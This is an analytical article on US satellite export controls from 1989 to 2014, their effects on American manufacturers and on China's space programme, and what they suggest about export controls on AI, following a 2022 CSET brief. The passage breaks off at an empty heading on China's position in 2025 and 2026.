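# "Decoupling in Strategic Technologies": US satellite export controls as a precedent for AI

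## The 2022 brief and the satellite controls it studies

*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies: From Satellites to Artificial Intelligence* is an issue brief about export controls, the rules that ban sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad or require a government licence to do so. Tim Hwang and Emily S. Weinstein, both research fellows at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published it there in July 2022, three months before the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips. Hwang had earlier led Google's public policy work on artificial intelligence, and Weinstein had studied China's science and technology system. They examine the decades-long American effort to keep satellite technology from rivals as a test case for similar controls on AI.

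"Decoupling" means using public policy to cut economic and technological ties between two countries, in this case the United States and China. Its advocates variously want to protect American industries, reduce dependence on Chinese supplies, or close off channels through which China might compromise US security, as in the dispute over 5G networks. Hwang and Weinstein study only export controls and related trade policies meant to keep a rival from catching up. They ask whether history supports the idea that such measures block a rival's access to an emerging technology and slow its progress, and, where the measures do help, what makes them work better or worse.

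### The argument

Their answer to the first question is a qualified yes. Export controls can reshape supply chains and limit what a rival can buy, but they usually hinder the rival and seldom stop it. They also lose most of their force as a rare technology becomes a commodity with many sellers. Hwang and Weinstein conclude that a motivated rival will eventually acquire a strategically important technology, and that controls can help determine when.

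The second answer is that controls work best on a concentrated supply chain, one whose essential suppliers are in one or a few countries that can deny access. Hwang and Weinstein attribute the temporary success of the satellite controls to this concentration. The same measures are weak when many interchangeable suppliers operate in many countries. Export controls therefore gain a government time, and they are attractive only if that time is valuable and the supply chain is concentrated enough for the controls to work.

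CSET's brief finds that some aspects of the AI competition justify looking for ways to impose a delay, even a temporary one, but that decoupling is a fundamentally limited way to do so.

A year earlier, in *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, Kline and Hwang (2021) had also concluded that controls only buy time, based on an annotated bibliography of decades of scholarship, much of it on the Soviet Union. They held that the deciding factor is whether the rival can get the technology from another country, and that governments must update their controls quickly as technology spreads. In the satellite case, US law prevented officials from following that last piece of advice for nearly fourteen years.

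### Two control lists

The State Department keeps the United States Munitions List, which covers arms, and governs it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses. A commercial communications satellite could belong on either list. It is built to relay civilian voice, data and video, but it often carries military data too, and the techniques for attaching it to a rocket also apply to ballistic missiles.

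The comparison below follows *Export Controls* (1998), Senate testimony by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It describes the two systems as they stood in September 1998.

| | Commerce Control List | Munitions List |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Five agencies, with Commerce leading the process | Usually State and Defense, without Commerce |
| What they weigh | Economic and trade interests alongside security and foreign policy | Security and foreign policy only |
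| Reach of the controls | Particular destinations, for particular reasons | All destinations |
| Licence to market a satellite | Not needed | Needed |
| Notice to Congress | Only for items under antiterrorism controls | For every satellite |

Commerce also had to act on an application within 90 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, while State's reviews had no deadline and tended to take longer because fewer people worked on them.

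Much of the burden on satellite makers came from restrictions on what they could tell launch companies. Planning a launch takes several years of meetings, in which the satellite maker's engineers tell the rocket's engineers about the satellite's dimensions, weight and connections, known as "form, fit and function" data. A Commerce licence for the satellite covered this basic information, and only discussions that went further needed State's approval. Under State's own system, the company needed a separate technical assistance agreement, which listed the information it could share and gave the Defense Department a chance to examine it.

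State's control also continued after export. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), a foreign company that built a Munitions List part into its own satellite needed a further American licence to sell the satellite, however minor the part. Commerce's rules normally waive this requirement when controlled US content makes up less than 25 per cent of the product's value. The Munitions List also covered every component specifically designed or modified for a satellite, so a solar array sized for a communications satellite came under much the same controls as a military imaging satellite. Foreign manufacturers could avoid these controls by not using American suppliers, and some began to develop "ITAR-free" satellites.

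Whether an item could be exported to China sometimes depended on which list it was on. Sanctions that Congress passed in 1990, after the crackdown on protesters in Tiananmen Square, barred US satellites on either list from launch on Chinese rockets unless the President granted a waiver. They also banned all exports of Munitions List items to China, but dual-use parts remained eligible for a licence. When the United States imposed sanctions on China over missile proliferation in 1993, the State Department approved no satellite exports, but satellites on the Commerce Department's list could still be exported.

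### From Tiananmen to the 1999 transfer

American manufacturers had turned to foreign rockets as demand for launches grew. In 1988 President Reagan decided to let China launch US-built satellites, and an agreement of January 1989 provided for nine launches through 1994. The Tiananmen sanctions interrupted these launches but did not end them. Shirley Kan (2003), in *China*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, counts 13 presidential waivers covering 20 satellite projects between 1989 and 1998. GAO testified that, as of September 1998, neither State nor Commerce had refused any licence application for a satellite launch. Instead, each licence required safeguards, including a plan for what company engineers could disclose and Defense Department monitors at technical meetings and at the launch site. The 1990s therefore offer little evidence on what refusing launches outright would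 have achieved.

Over the same years, control of the satellites themselves moved to Commerce. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush ordered dual-use items removed from the Munitions List unless removal would jeopardize significant security interests. This would bring the American list closer to the one the United States shared with its allies. State gave up some communications satellites in October 1992 but kept those with any of nine militarily sensitive features, such as resistance to jamming, encryption, or direct links between satellites. Manufacturers pressed for the rest to be transferred too. The Secretary of State refused in October 1995, Commerce appealed, and in March 1996 President Clinton transferred all commercial communications satellites. The regulations followed that autumn. Commerce added controls meant to mirror State's, but the Defense Department lost influence.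 State had routinely deferred to Defense's security objections, whereas under Commerce, Defense had to persuade a majority of five agencies or take the matter to cabinet level.

Two Chinese launch failures then called the arrangement into question. In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded and destroyed Apstar-2, a Hughes satellite. In February 1996 another destroyed Intelsat 708, which Loral had built. Insurers wanted outside engineers to investigate the causes. This work is more sensitive than the launch itself, because explaining why a rocket failed may also teach its makers how to build a reliable one. Most of the Long March series used the same booster as a Chinese intercontinental missile.

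Hughes examined the first failure with Chinese engineers between February and August 1995. According to Kan, one Commerce licensing officer cleared the company's report for release to China without consulting State or Defense. Pentagon reviewers concluded in December 1998 that Hughes had given the Chinese enough know-how to correct faulty models of the stresses on the rocket, including its nose cone. Hughes denied that it had advanced China's missiles and pointed to Commerce's approval.

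The second case involved both companies. Loral chaired a review committee that included Hughes and checked China's finding that a defective solder joint in the guidance system had caused the crash. The committee agreed with the finding but thought more tests were needed. Its members met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese staff without a US monitor present, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Their report reached the Chinese before Loral had consulted the State Department. Loral admitted that this broke its own policies, but said it had not passed on any significant technology or told China how to fix the rocket.

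Official bodies disagreed about how much China gained. A classified Pentagon study of May 1997 reportedly found that Loral and Hughes had significantly improved the guidance and control of Chinese nuclear missiles. A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that both firms had deliberately acted without the required licence in 1996. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed and judged that help from other countries was probably more important, but it warned that the information could improve future missiles. The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations without prosecuting. Loral reached a $20 million civil settlement in January 2002 without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in March 2003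 and expressed regret for not obtaining licences.

The 1996 transfer caused neither episode, because it took effect only after both reviews. The earlier transfer did matter in the Hughes case, because Commerce had licensed Apstar-2 and Defense monitored only launches under State licences. But State's rules already required its approval for work on a launch failure, as the department pointed out in *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999). The companies were accused of giving advice without a licence, and Congress could have responded by tightening the rules on failure reviews and restoring the monitors.

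The U.S. Congress chose a much broader remedy before the Cox committee had finished its report. The defence authorization act for fiscal 1999 (*Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*), which Clinton signed on 17 October 1998, moved every satellite and related item on the Commerce Control List to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. It exempted only licences already issued and applications already filed. For launches outside NATO and other major allies, exporters needed a technology control plan approved by the Defense Department and had to pay for Defense monitors at every stage. Any American who took part in investigating a failed launch needed a State licence and a monitor.

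The House had voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China outright. House and Senate negotiators left the ban out, but the trade stopped anyway. China launched four US satellites in December 1998 and June 1999 on approvals that predated the change. The Departments of Defense and State reported in 2012 that no President had since approved a waiver for a satellite under a Munitions List licence.

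The State Department's implementing rule of March 1999 applied to all spacecraft except the International Space Station, their specially designed parts, and all technical data for launch support, including the basic form, fit and function data that Commerce licences had covered. A company needed an agreement with State before assisting a foreign customer, even if everything it planned to say was already public. It also needed approval before sending technical data to an insurer.

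The act also took away the President's power to decide which list satellites belonged on. For any other dual-use product, the administration could relax controls once the product became widely available or mainly civilian, but for satellites it needed a new act of Congress. Clinton (1998), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, promised to apply the provisions in a way that supported legitimate exports, with timetables like those for dual-use goods. The chairmen of six congressional committees warned him not to violate the law, and State's plan of January 1999 gave the Defense Department a veto over licences and Commerce only a right to comment. If Hwang and Weinstein are right that controls weaken as a technology spreads, this was a serious design flaw, because officials had to keep restricting products after the restrictions had stopped delaying anyone.

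### The reversal

Congress ordered a review in October 2009, through section 1248 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2010. The Departments of Defense and State delivered the final "Section 1248" report in April 2012. They concluded that the law on satellite exports had brought "no noticeable benefit to national security" for commonly available satellites. Communications satellites without classified components, and imaging satellites below certain performance thresholds, contained nothing unique to the military or critical to its advantage. The United States was the only spacefaring country that treated all commercial satellites as munitions. Much of the argument rested on foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get an equivalent product from a country that does not apply the control. Buyers often could, and when they did, the United States lost the sale and could no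 longer see what they were building.

The licensing figures support the departments' complaint about wasted effort. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and 4 per cent with conditions, and denied or returned only 0.3 per cent. Because these figures cover only partner countries, they do not show whether the controls hampered China.

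The departments took a different view of China. They reported that American re-export rules had recently blocked a Chinese attempt to buy a complete European constellation of imaging satellites, because the satellites contained US technology. This is a clear example of a control working through a concentrated supply chain, and the control depended on European firms continuing to buy American parts. The departments acknowledged that China had made significant advances in space while under sanctions, but inferred that China would acquire more US technology if Washington relaxed the rules. They also credited the monitors, reporting that they knew of no unauthorized transfer of technology after more than 100 monitored launches.

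They therefore proposed to vary the controls by destination. The less sensitive satellites and parts would move to Commerce, and many sales to the 36 partner countries would need no individual licence. For China and other countries under US arms embargoes, officials would presume denial, and the 25 per cent allowance would not apply. A European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would still need a US licence to go to China, and would almost certainly not get one. State would keep control of advice on failed launches for all satellites.

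None of this could happen until Congress returned the authority it had taken in 1998, which it did in late 2012 through the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2013. Defense Daily's *Congress Moves To Relax Commercial Satellite Export Controls* describes the bill's compromise text as repealing part of the earlier law. The State Department proposed a revised satellite category in May 2013, which Keith Cowing wrote about in *ITAR Amendment* (2013). In 2014 the administration transferred many commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce Control List, but the ban on exporting them to China remained.

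## What happened to US satellite makers after 1999

The satellite controls are best known for the harm they did to American industry. The published introduction to Hwang and Weinstein's brief does not mention this harm, although the notes to a podcast they recorded in November 2022 list it as a topic. The harm matters to their argument because foreign customers who give up on American suppliers pay others to replace them, which makes the supply chain less concentrated. US manufacturers certainly lost market share after satellites returned to the Munitions List in March 1999, but analysts still disagree about how much they lost and how much of the loss the controls caused.

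### Market share

Most of the published figures come from two trade associations that wanted Congress to change the rules, the Satellite Industry Association (SIA) and the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA). *Common Ground*, by SIA's executive director, Clayton Mowry, made an early comparison in September 2000. Flight International reported SIA's count for the full year. Later SIA figures appear in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) and in *Written Testimony for Patricia A. Cooper* (2012), the SIA president's evidence to Congress. The main government study is the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Commerce. The *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, repeats that study's market shares. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space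 Review, gives another pair of figures.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowry | Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| Flight International | Orders for communications satellites | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
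| Via Satellite | Global market, unit not given | 61% (2000) | 41% (2005) |
| Cooper | Revenue from completed satellites | 75% (1995) | 41% (2005) |
| The Space Review | Commercial communications satellites, unit not given | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (since 1999) |

These figures cannot be combined into a single series. A count of contracts gives a cheap satellite the same weight as an expensive one, and it includes each sale when the customer signs. Revenue figures include the sale in the year of launch, typically two or three years later, so the US share in 2000 could be both 61 per cent and 45 per cent. The 61 per cent figure, if it is SIA's usual revenue measure, mostly covers satellites ordered before the law changed, while the 45 per cent figure covers new orders. US manufacturers won only 13 orders in 2000 and European ones 16, so a single order moved the share by more than three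 percentage points.

The size of the decline also depends on which satellites are counted. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce, the US share of all commercial communications satellite sales had fallen by 20 per cent since 1999, but the US share of geostationary sales had fallen by only 10 per cent. Geostationary satellites orbit at the height where they appear fixed in the sky, and operators buy them one or a few at a time. In the late 1990s the American companies Iridium and Globalstar also launched large networks of satellites into lower orbits, which inflated the US figures for those years.

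SIA's revenue totals include government satellites, so they reflect the Pentagon's budget as well as competition for foreign customers. Because SIA did not collect these totals before 1996, Cooper's figure for 1995 must come from another count. AIA's figures are also inconsistent. In 2009 the association reported a fall from 73 to 27 per cent (Via Satellite, *AIA Pushes For Easing Export Controls On Satellites*), and in 2012 it reported a fall from 65 per cent to as low as 30 (SatNews).

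Accounts also differ on whether the US share recovered. Cooper told Congress in February 2012 that it had stayed between 35 and 50 per cent since 2005. John Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, used SIA revenue data to argue that the share was already returning to its pre-1999 level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while State still controlled satellites. Hoffner's data are strong evidence against the claim that the controls permanently destroyed the industry's position. The controls may still have done harm, because the share might have been higher without them, as Hoffner accepts, and some of the recovery may have come from government orders.

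### Estimates of lost sales

The Space Review's estimate of $2.5–6.0 billion for 1999 to early 2006 has two parts. The first, an estimated $1.5–3.0 billion, is for more than six satellites that Chinese operators ordered from European and Israeli builders. The remaining $1.0–3.0 billion is for three to six contracts outside China. Satellite executives thought US companies had declined to bid for these because they expected trouble with licences.

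The estimate works out to as much as $500 million per satellite. That is the top of the essay's range for the cost of a satellite including launch and insurance, so the manufacturers themselves probably lost less. But the total seems to leave out non-Chinese orders that went to foreign rivals. In 2003, for example, the operator Arabsat bought two satellites from Astrium, a European manufacturer, instead of Lockheed Martin, its traditional supplier. At least half of the estimate is lost sales to China, the country the controls were aimed at, so only the rest is an unintended cost.

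In two government surveys, companies reported their losses from export controls. In the 2007 study, 202 companies and business units reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to ITAR between 2003 and 2006, or $588 million a year. Hoffner puts this at about 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1 per cent of its total revenue, since most of its customers were American. For the 2014 study, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked exporters to choose a range for their losses between 2009 and 2012. It added up the low ends of these ranges and then the high ends, which gave a total of $988 million to $2 billion, including losses under Commerce's rules as well as State's. About a third of the 995 exporters reported a loss, most of them less than $2 million. Both surveys relied on companies' own explanations of why sales fell through, and companies that disliked the rules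 had a reason to blame them.

AIA's estimate is far larger. Its president, Marion Blakey, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2012 that manufacturers had lost $20.8 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, along with 8,710 direct jobs a year. Including indirect jobs, the total was 27,893 a year, which Blakey attributed only "in part" to the controls.

According to AIA's announcement in SpaceNews, more than 70 per cent of the manufacturers that answered its survey reported lost sales. Neither the announcement nor Blakey's spoken testimony explains how AIA turned the answers into a total. That total comes to about $1.9 billion a year, more than three times the loss that companies reported in the 2007 survey. Worldwide satellite manufacturing brought in roughly $10 billion a year in this period, so losing 20 percentage points of market share would cost about $22 billion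 over eleven years. AIA's total is therefore about what one would get by blaming the controls for the entire decline in market share.

### From licence delays to ITAR-free satellites

The State Department denied fewer than 1 per cent of ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006, so refusals cannot explain most of the losses that companies reported. Companies mainly blamed the wait. A satellite needed nine licences on average, and approval took about four months, according to *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002), a report by a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington. Meanwhile, the buyer was paying interest on the money committed to the satellite and earning nothing from it. Manufacturers faced penalties for late delivery, so they quoted later dates to allow for slow licensing. The delay was hard to predict,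 which made an American satellite a riskier purchase even when the licence eventually arrived.

Foreign satellite builders had a similar reason to avoid American parts, since even a $15 component triggered State Department re-export licensing. CSIS describes a US supplier that waited so long for permission to bid on $50 million of electronic modules that the European builder bought them from European and Japanese firms. Nigel Doran of Com Dev, a Canadian component maker, told Via Satellite in 2008 that the company took 10 to 12 months to produce a set of filters for a spacecraft and could not wait three months for a licence to import a connector. Com Dev had cut its American purchases, and Doran said the large European builders were penalising suppliers whose use of ITAR parts affected the builders' programmes.

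Some foreign firms then learned to make what they used to buy. In the 2014 survey, 128 organisations said the controls had helped create foreign competitors. One very small American company reported that European and Japanese firms were arranging to license its technology and build their own thrusters because it had such difficulty selling abroad.

A Lockheed Martin executive cited by CSIS estimated that US suppliers' share of the satellite component market fell from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 2000, while European suppliers' share rose from less than 10 per cent to 34 per cent. Some of the US loss may have come before the rules changed, since the estimate starts four years earlier.

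The best-known beneficiary was Alcatel, a French manufacturer that began marketing an ITAR-free satellite in 2002. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review. The European Space Agency and the French space agency helped fund the satellite's development. The satellite cost more than an American equivalent, but its owner could launch it on a Chinese rocket. For one such satellite, China's launch bid was as much as 40 per cent below its Western competitors', according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*.

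Alcatel's growth is weaker evidence than it first appears. Hoffner notes that the first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005, and manufacturers' revenue figures count a satellite only when it launches. If The Space Review's market shares are based on revenue, ITAR-free sales contributed nothing to the doubling by 2004, though they could have if the shares are based on orders. Alcatel might also have won customers who preferred to avoid American manufacturers, whatever parts Alcatel's satellites contained.

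The ITAR-free market also remained small. Cooper counted 13 launches of European ITAR-free satellites by February 2012, with another seven sold or under construction. Astrium, the other large European builder, chose not to compete for this business. Its head of strategy, Colin Paynter, told Via Satellite in 2011 that the product was a niche and that avoiding American components would mean a trade-off in quality. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned its ITAR-free line by 2013. The State Department found that the company's most profitable ITAR-free model had always contained controlled American parts, because several US suppliers had shipped them without the necessary licences.

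### Slump, exchange rates and European policy

The rules changed just before demand from telecommunications companies collapsed. A smaller market and a smaller US share of it both reduce revenue, but the controls could have caused only the loss of share. Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on satellites and US manufacturers win 60 per cent, or $6 billion. If spending falls to $8 billion and the US share holds, US revenue falls by $1.2 billion, to $4.8 billion. If the share then drops to 40 per cent, revenue falls by another $1.6 billion, to $3.2 billion. In this example, the controls could account for at most $1.6 billion of the $2.8 billion lost, because the rest comes from the fall in demand.

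*Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb 2005) reports that customers worldwide ordered only four commercial satellites in 2002. Loral, one of the three large US builders, filed for bankruptcy in July 2003. Iridium and Globalstar had also gone bankrupt, and Teledesic had cancelled its planned network. Because these were American ventures, their failure could reduce the US share of the market as well as its total size. Satellites ordered in 2002 would have launched around 2004 or 2005, so the often-quoted 41 per cent for 2005 is probably based on very few sales.

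A shrinking market does not fully explain the fall in US manufacturers' revenue. The Space Review calculated that their average revenue was 35 per cent lower in 2001–2003 than in 1996–2000, while the 2007 government study describes worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue as relatively flat over the previous decade. If both are right, American firms lost much more than the industry as a whole.

A strong dollar made European satellites cheaper than American ones. CSIS considered this the most convincing explanation other than export controls, but doubted that it was enough to explain the fall in the US share of satellite orders. The dollar rose by 7–8 per cent in 2000, yet total US exports kept growing until the last quarter. Other large American companies estimated that the currency had reduced their sales by only 2 to 4 per cent. CSIS also compared satellites with large passenger jets,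 another American aerospace export with a European rival. The US share of orders for both fell in 1999, but the share of jet orders recovered in 2000 and the share of satellite orders did not. The comparison is useful evidence, but it covers only two years in markets where a few large orders can change the result.

European governments were also helping their manufacturers through mergers and subsidies, and France owned part of Alcatel. Some of this support was a response to the controls. In the 2007 survey, American companies claimed that the European Space Agency had told European firms to find non-US sources and had paid for competing products partly to avoid ITAR. But Europe and several Asian countries had their own military and economic reasons to build satellites. Hoffner argues that new competitors would have appeared anyway, and points out that the State Department had controlled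 American satellite exports for most of the period since 1976, when US manufacturers led the market.

That history suggests that US manufacturers lost more business under the same rules as their competitors improved. Foreign customers tolerated American licensing when they had no good alternative, but some stopped once European builders could offer one. The controls probably drove away identifiable customers and gave foreign component makers business they would not otherwise have had. But the US share was likely to fall in that period anyway, and none of the estimates separates the effect of the controls from that decline.

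To test whether export controls caused US satellite makers to lose market share, one would need to compare orders from foreign and American buyers before and after March 1999. The comparison should use contract dates, cover only geostationary satellites, and exclude government orders and sales to China. A strong dollar or a better European product should have reduced US manufacturers' sales to both groups. If they lost share mainly among foreign buyers, the controls would be a more likely cause.

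Even this test would somewhat understate the effect of the controls, because they also affected domestic sales. Mowry pointed out that European companies provided more than 70 per cent of launch insurance, so an American operator needed a State Department licence even to launch an American satellite on an American rocket. The relaxation of the controls in 2014 allows a second test. If the controls had been holding US manufacturers back, their share of new orders from foreign buyers outside China should have risen afterwards by more than their share of domestic orders.

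## Whether the controls slowed China's satellite programme

The controls could deny China American satellites, American parts and know-how, and foreign customers for its rockets. Chinese operators stopped buying American satellites almost immediately. American parts became harder to get, and for about a decade few foreign customers used Chinese rockets. China still built the second-largest satellite fleet in the world. This record is consistent with CSET's finding of "temporary success", but nobody has measured how long the delay lasted. In some fields, the controls may have sped up China's progress.

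### US-built satellites

Between the change in the law and January 2006, no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to US export rules, according to The Space Review. Operators bought from European and Israeli builders instead, especially Alcatel (later Thales Alenia Space). In 2007 *China Launches New Communications Satellite* described Thales as the only Western builder with a product line designed to avoid the American restrictions. SatNews reported that by October 2009 Chinese operators had ordered Apstar 6, Chinasat 6B, Chinasat 9 and Apstar 7 from the company, as well as the earlier Sinosat 1. Chinese rockets launched the first ITAR-free satellite on 12 April 2005 and Chinasat 6B on 5 July 2007.

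The Hong Kong operator APT bought satellites from American, European and then Chinese manufacturers. Loral in California built Apstar 2R, which a Long March rocket launched in October 1997. In October 2009 APT ordered a replacement, Apstar 7, from Thales for €128.5 million, according to SpaceNews. Apstar 7 had 56 transponders, the units that receive and retransmit signals, and an expected life of at least 15 years, so it was not an obviously poor substitute. For Apstar 9, APT chose a DFH-4 satellite from the state-owned China Academy of Space Technology. Apstar 9 launched on 16 October 2015, according to Seradata's *Long March 3B/G2 successfully launches Apstar 9* (2015).

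By then Thales had given up its ITAR-free line. The State Department's case against Aeroflex, one of Thales's American suppliers, gives an idea of what China had been getting. Between 2001 and 2003 Aeroflex shipped to France 100 radiation-hardened chips customised for Thales's Spacebus 4000 satellites, and the chips were later launched into space from China. The department charged that the exports gave China "a more reliable satellite capability", according to SpaceNews. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million fine.

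The case shows that American parts reached China despite the controls, and that Europe was a less dependable alternative than it seemed. Thales may have had no good substitute for the American chips, or may have seen no need for one because its suppliers had classed the parts as exempt from ITAR. Either way, stricter enforcement could have interrupted the sales years earlier, and only one Western company was building such satellites for China. The US government reported in 2012, however, that US re-export rules had stopped China from buying a complete European constellation of imaging satellites.

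China was also building satellites for export, and by early 2006 it had sold the DFH-4 to Nigeria and Venezuela. Blaine Curcio, who runs a consultancy on the Chinese space industry, told a congressional commission that the China Academy of Space Technology now makes geostationary satellites "pretty competently" (Curcio (2025), in *China's Commercial Space Industry and Supply Chains*). For ordinary communications satellites, the controls changed which suppliers Chinese operators bought from, and the operators eventually bought from Chinese manufacturers.

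### Parts and know-how

The evidence that denial hurt is stronger for parts, particularly radiation-hardened chips. Radiation in space degrades ordinary electronics, and few companies make chips that withstand it. *PRC Space and Missile Capabilities* (Pollpeter, 2023) notes that these chips often feature in American enforcement cases involving China, and suggests that a shortage of good ones may be one reason why Chinese spacecraft have had shorter working lives than American ones. Philip Chaohui He, for example, received a three-year sentence for trying to export $549,654 worth of hardened memory chips to China by loading them onto a ship owned by a Chinese state enterprise, according to the Export Law Blog. Such cases show that Chinese buyers wanted American chips enough to break the law, but they give little indication of how many chips got through.

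China has since made most of these parts itself. *Orbital Geopolitics* (Junusova, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2026), a report for the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), describes the country as "basically self-sufficient" in hardened chips. Chinese chips run in the core module of China's space station, and in early 2025 researchers tested high-voltage ones on the Tianzhou-8 cargo spacecraft. The technology still trails that of Western firms such as BAE Systems and Microchip, and production is too small to make it an easy commercial business. The report gives no date for when China became self-sufficient. If it was recent, the controls on these chips had some effect for much of the period since 1999, including long after Chinese operators had found other sources of complete satellites.

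Hardened chips also matter less than they did. The Earth's magnetic field partly shields satellites in low orbits from radiation, so the builders of large internet constellations can use cheaper electronics designed for the ground. Aviation Week's *China’s Electronics Industry Could Upend America’s Lead In Space* (2026) points out that China makes such electronics in enormous volume. A ban on specialised parts would do little to hold back these satellites, even if China could not make the parts itself.

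China obtained know-how mainly from Russia and Ukraine. China and Russia resumed space cooperation in the 1990s and set up regular talks between their premiers in 1997. The Chinese space agency counted more than 100 joint projects between 2001 and 2016, and an agreement for 2018–2022 covered rocket engines, satellite navigation and electronic components for space. Ukraine had inherited a large part of the Soviet rocket industry and from 1995 worked with China on subjects including engines and new materials. Pollpeter thinks that Russia's 2022 invasion probably ended this work. The number and length of these programmes suggest that China learned a good deal, but they do not show which technologies it acquired, and Pollpeter acknowledges that the details are hard to establish.

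Two cases of European cooperation came too late to explain how China caught up in the 2000s. In 2017 German and US-based partners formed a company, KLEO Connect, with state-linked Chinese investors to launch more than 300 internet satellites. The venture ended in lawsuits. The German side accused the Chinese side of trying to use the venture's radio frequencies for its own constellation, which the Chinese company disputes. In 2020 the Chinese satellite maker Spacety launched the first satellite propelled by iodine, using a thruster from the French start-up ThrustMe. Junusova and colleagues say that European expertise and frequencies may have helped China's internet constellations.

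US export controls cut off most direct American supplies of satellite technology to China, but China still bought European satellites and worked closely with Russian engineers. Kim therefore goes too far in claiming, in an article on China's space programme, that US controls since 1999 have effectively prevented China from getting foreign satellite technology.

### Launches for foreign customers

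Because almost every Western satellite contained controlled American parts, China lost launch customers even in countries that had imposed no ban. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, counted 41 launches worldwide between April and September 2010, including seven by China. It classed ten of the 41 as commercial, none of them Chinese. The FAA's *Semi-Annual Launch Report* (2010) also shows no Chinese commercial launches from 2005 to 2009. The FAA classes a launch as commercial if it was open to international competition or licensed by the agency, so its count can leave out a Chinese operator's satellite launched on a Chinese rocket, as it did with Chinasat 6B.

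Foreign launch business returned to China slowly. After the Chinasat 6B launch in 2007, Aviation Week's *Indonesian Order Underscores Resurgence of China's Long March* described China as "inching back" into the market. A Long March rocket launched W3C, an ITAR-free satellite owned by the European operator Eutelsat, on 7 October 2011 (date from Connectivity Business News). It was the first launch of a Western-owned satellite on a Chinese rocket since 1999, according to *China launches European communications satellite*.

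China's rocket makers seem to have received enough money and practice from the Chinese government that lost sales did not slow their rocket development. The space journalist Peter de Selding, in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant*, judges that ITAR completely failed to slow rocket development, because domestic demand was strong, but did stunt China's growth as an exporter of launches. China's seven launches in six months of 2010, none for a commercial customer as the FAA defines it, support both conclusions.

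### Explanations for China's progress

In testimony to Congress's commission on economic and security relations with China in April 2023, Kevin Pollpeter called China's space and missile programmes an example of the limits of decoupling. Pollpeter, then a senior researcher at CNA, which does research for the US military, said China had become a world leader in both despite the satellite controls and a 2011 law that restricted its contacts with NASA.

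Pollpeter thinks China needed Russian help to make this progress, but that this help does not fully explain it. China also planned further ahead than the American annual budget allows. Its science plan for 2006–2020 set up 16 "megaprojects", four of them in space, and the state funded them over many years. From the 1990s the programme put one person in charge of each large project, introduced common standards and quality checks, and hired younger engineers while moving older ones into advisory posts. China also benefited from copying ideas. Once SpaceX had landed and reflown a rocket stage, Chinese companies knew this was possible, and export controls could not keep that knowledge from them.

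Pollpeter is less critical of export controls than the testimony's remark about decoupling suggests. Pollpeter accepts that isolating China may have worked in the short to medium term, and concludes that US efforts "likely only limited the speed of PRC progress rather than halted it". Hwang and Weinstein say much the same about satellites. Pollpeter also attributes the limited effect to other countries' willingness to share technology and to poor American enforcement, as one would expect if controls depend on a concentrated supply chain. But Pollpeter does not estimate how much time the controls gained, and treats missiles and satellites together, although China could never buy American missiles and had a foreign market in communications satellites.

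Some researchers make a stronger claim, that the controls helped China. Thomas Colvin, Irina Liu and Shirley Han studied China's commercial space companies for the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which advises the White House. The notes to Jordan Schneider's podcast interview with them list "how ITAR actually helped China's space industry grow" among the topics. The controls could plausibly have helped because a Chinese satellite maker that cannot buy an American part has to pay someone in China to develop it, and the new supplier then faces less competition. MERICS reports that the chief scientist of the state programme for hardened chips credits US controls with prompting Chinese scientists to develop alternatives. The scientist had an interest in presenting the programme as a success against foreign pressure, but the account fits what happened to the chips.

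It fits the start-ups less well. In an earlier interview for their own institute, the researchers and their project leader said that one of the Chinese industry's strengths was a large home market without foreign competitors (Lal, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *China's Commercial Space Sector*). But China's own rules keep foreigners out of much of that market. Its internet regulations, for example, protect Chinese constellations from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Most of the start-ups were founded after Beijing opened the sector to private investment in 2014, about fifteen years after Congress tightened the satellite controls. And in 2020 Colvin had seen nothing from them that American companies had not already demonstrated. The controls may have created business for Chinese suppliers while also making Chinese satellites worse, for a time, than they would have been with American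 parts.

### China's position in 2025 and 2026

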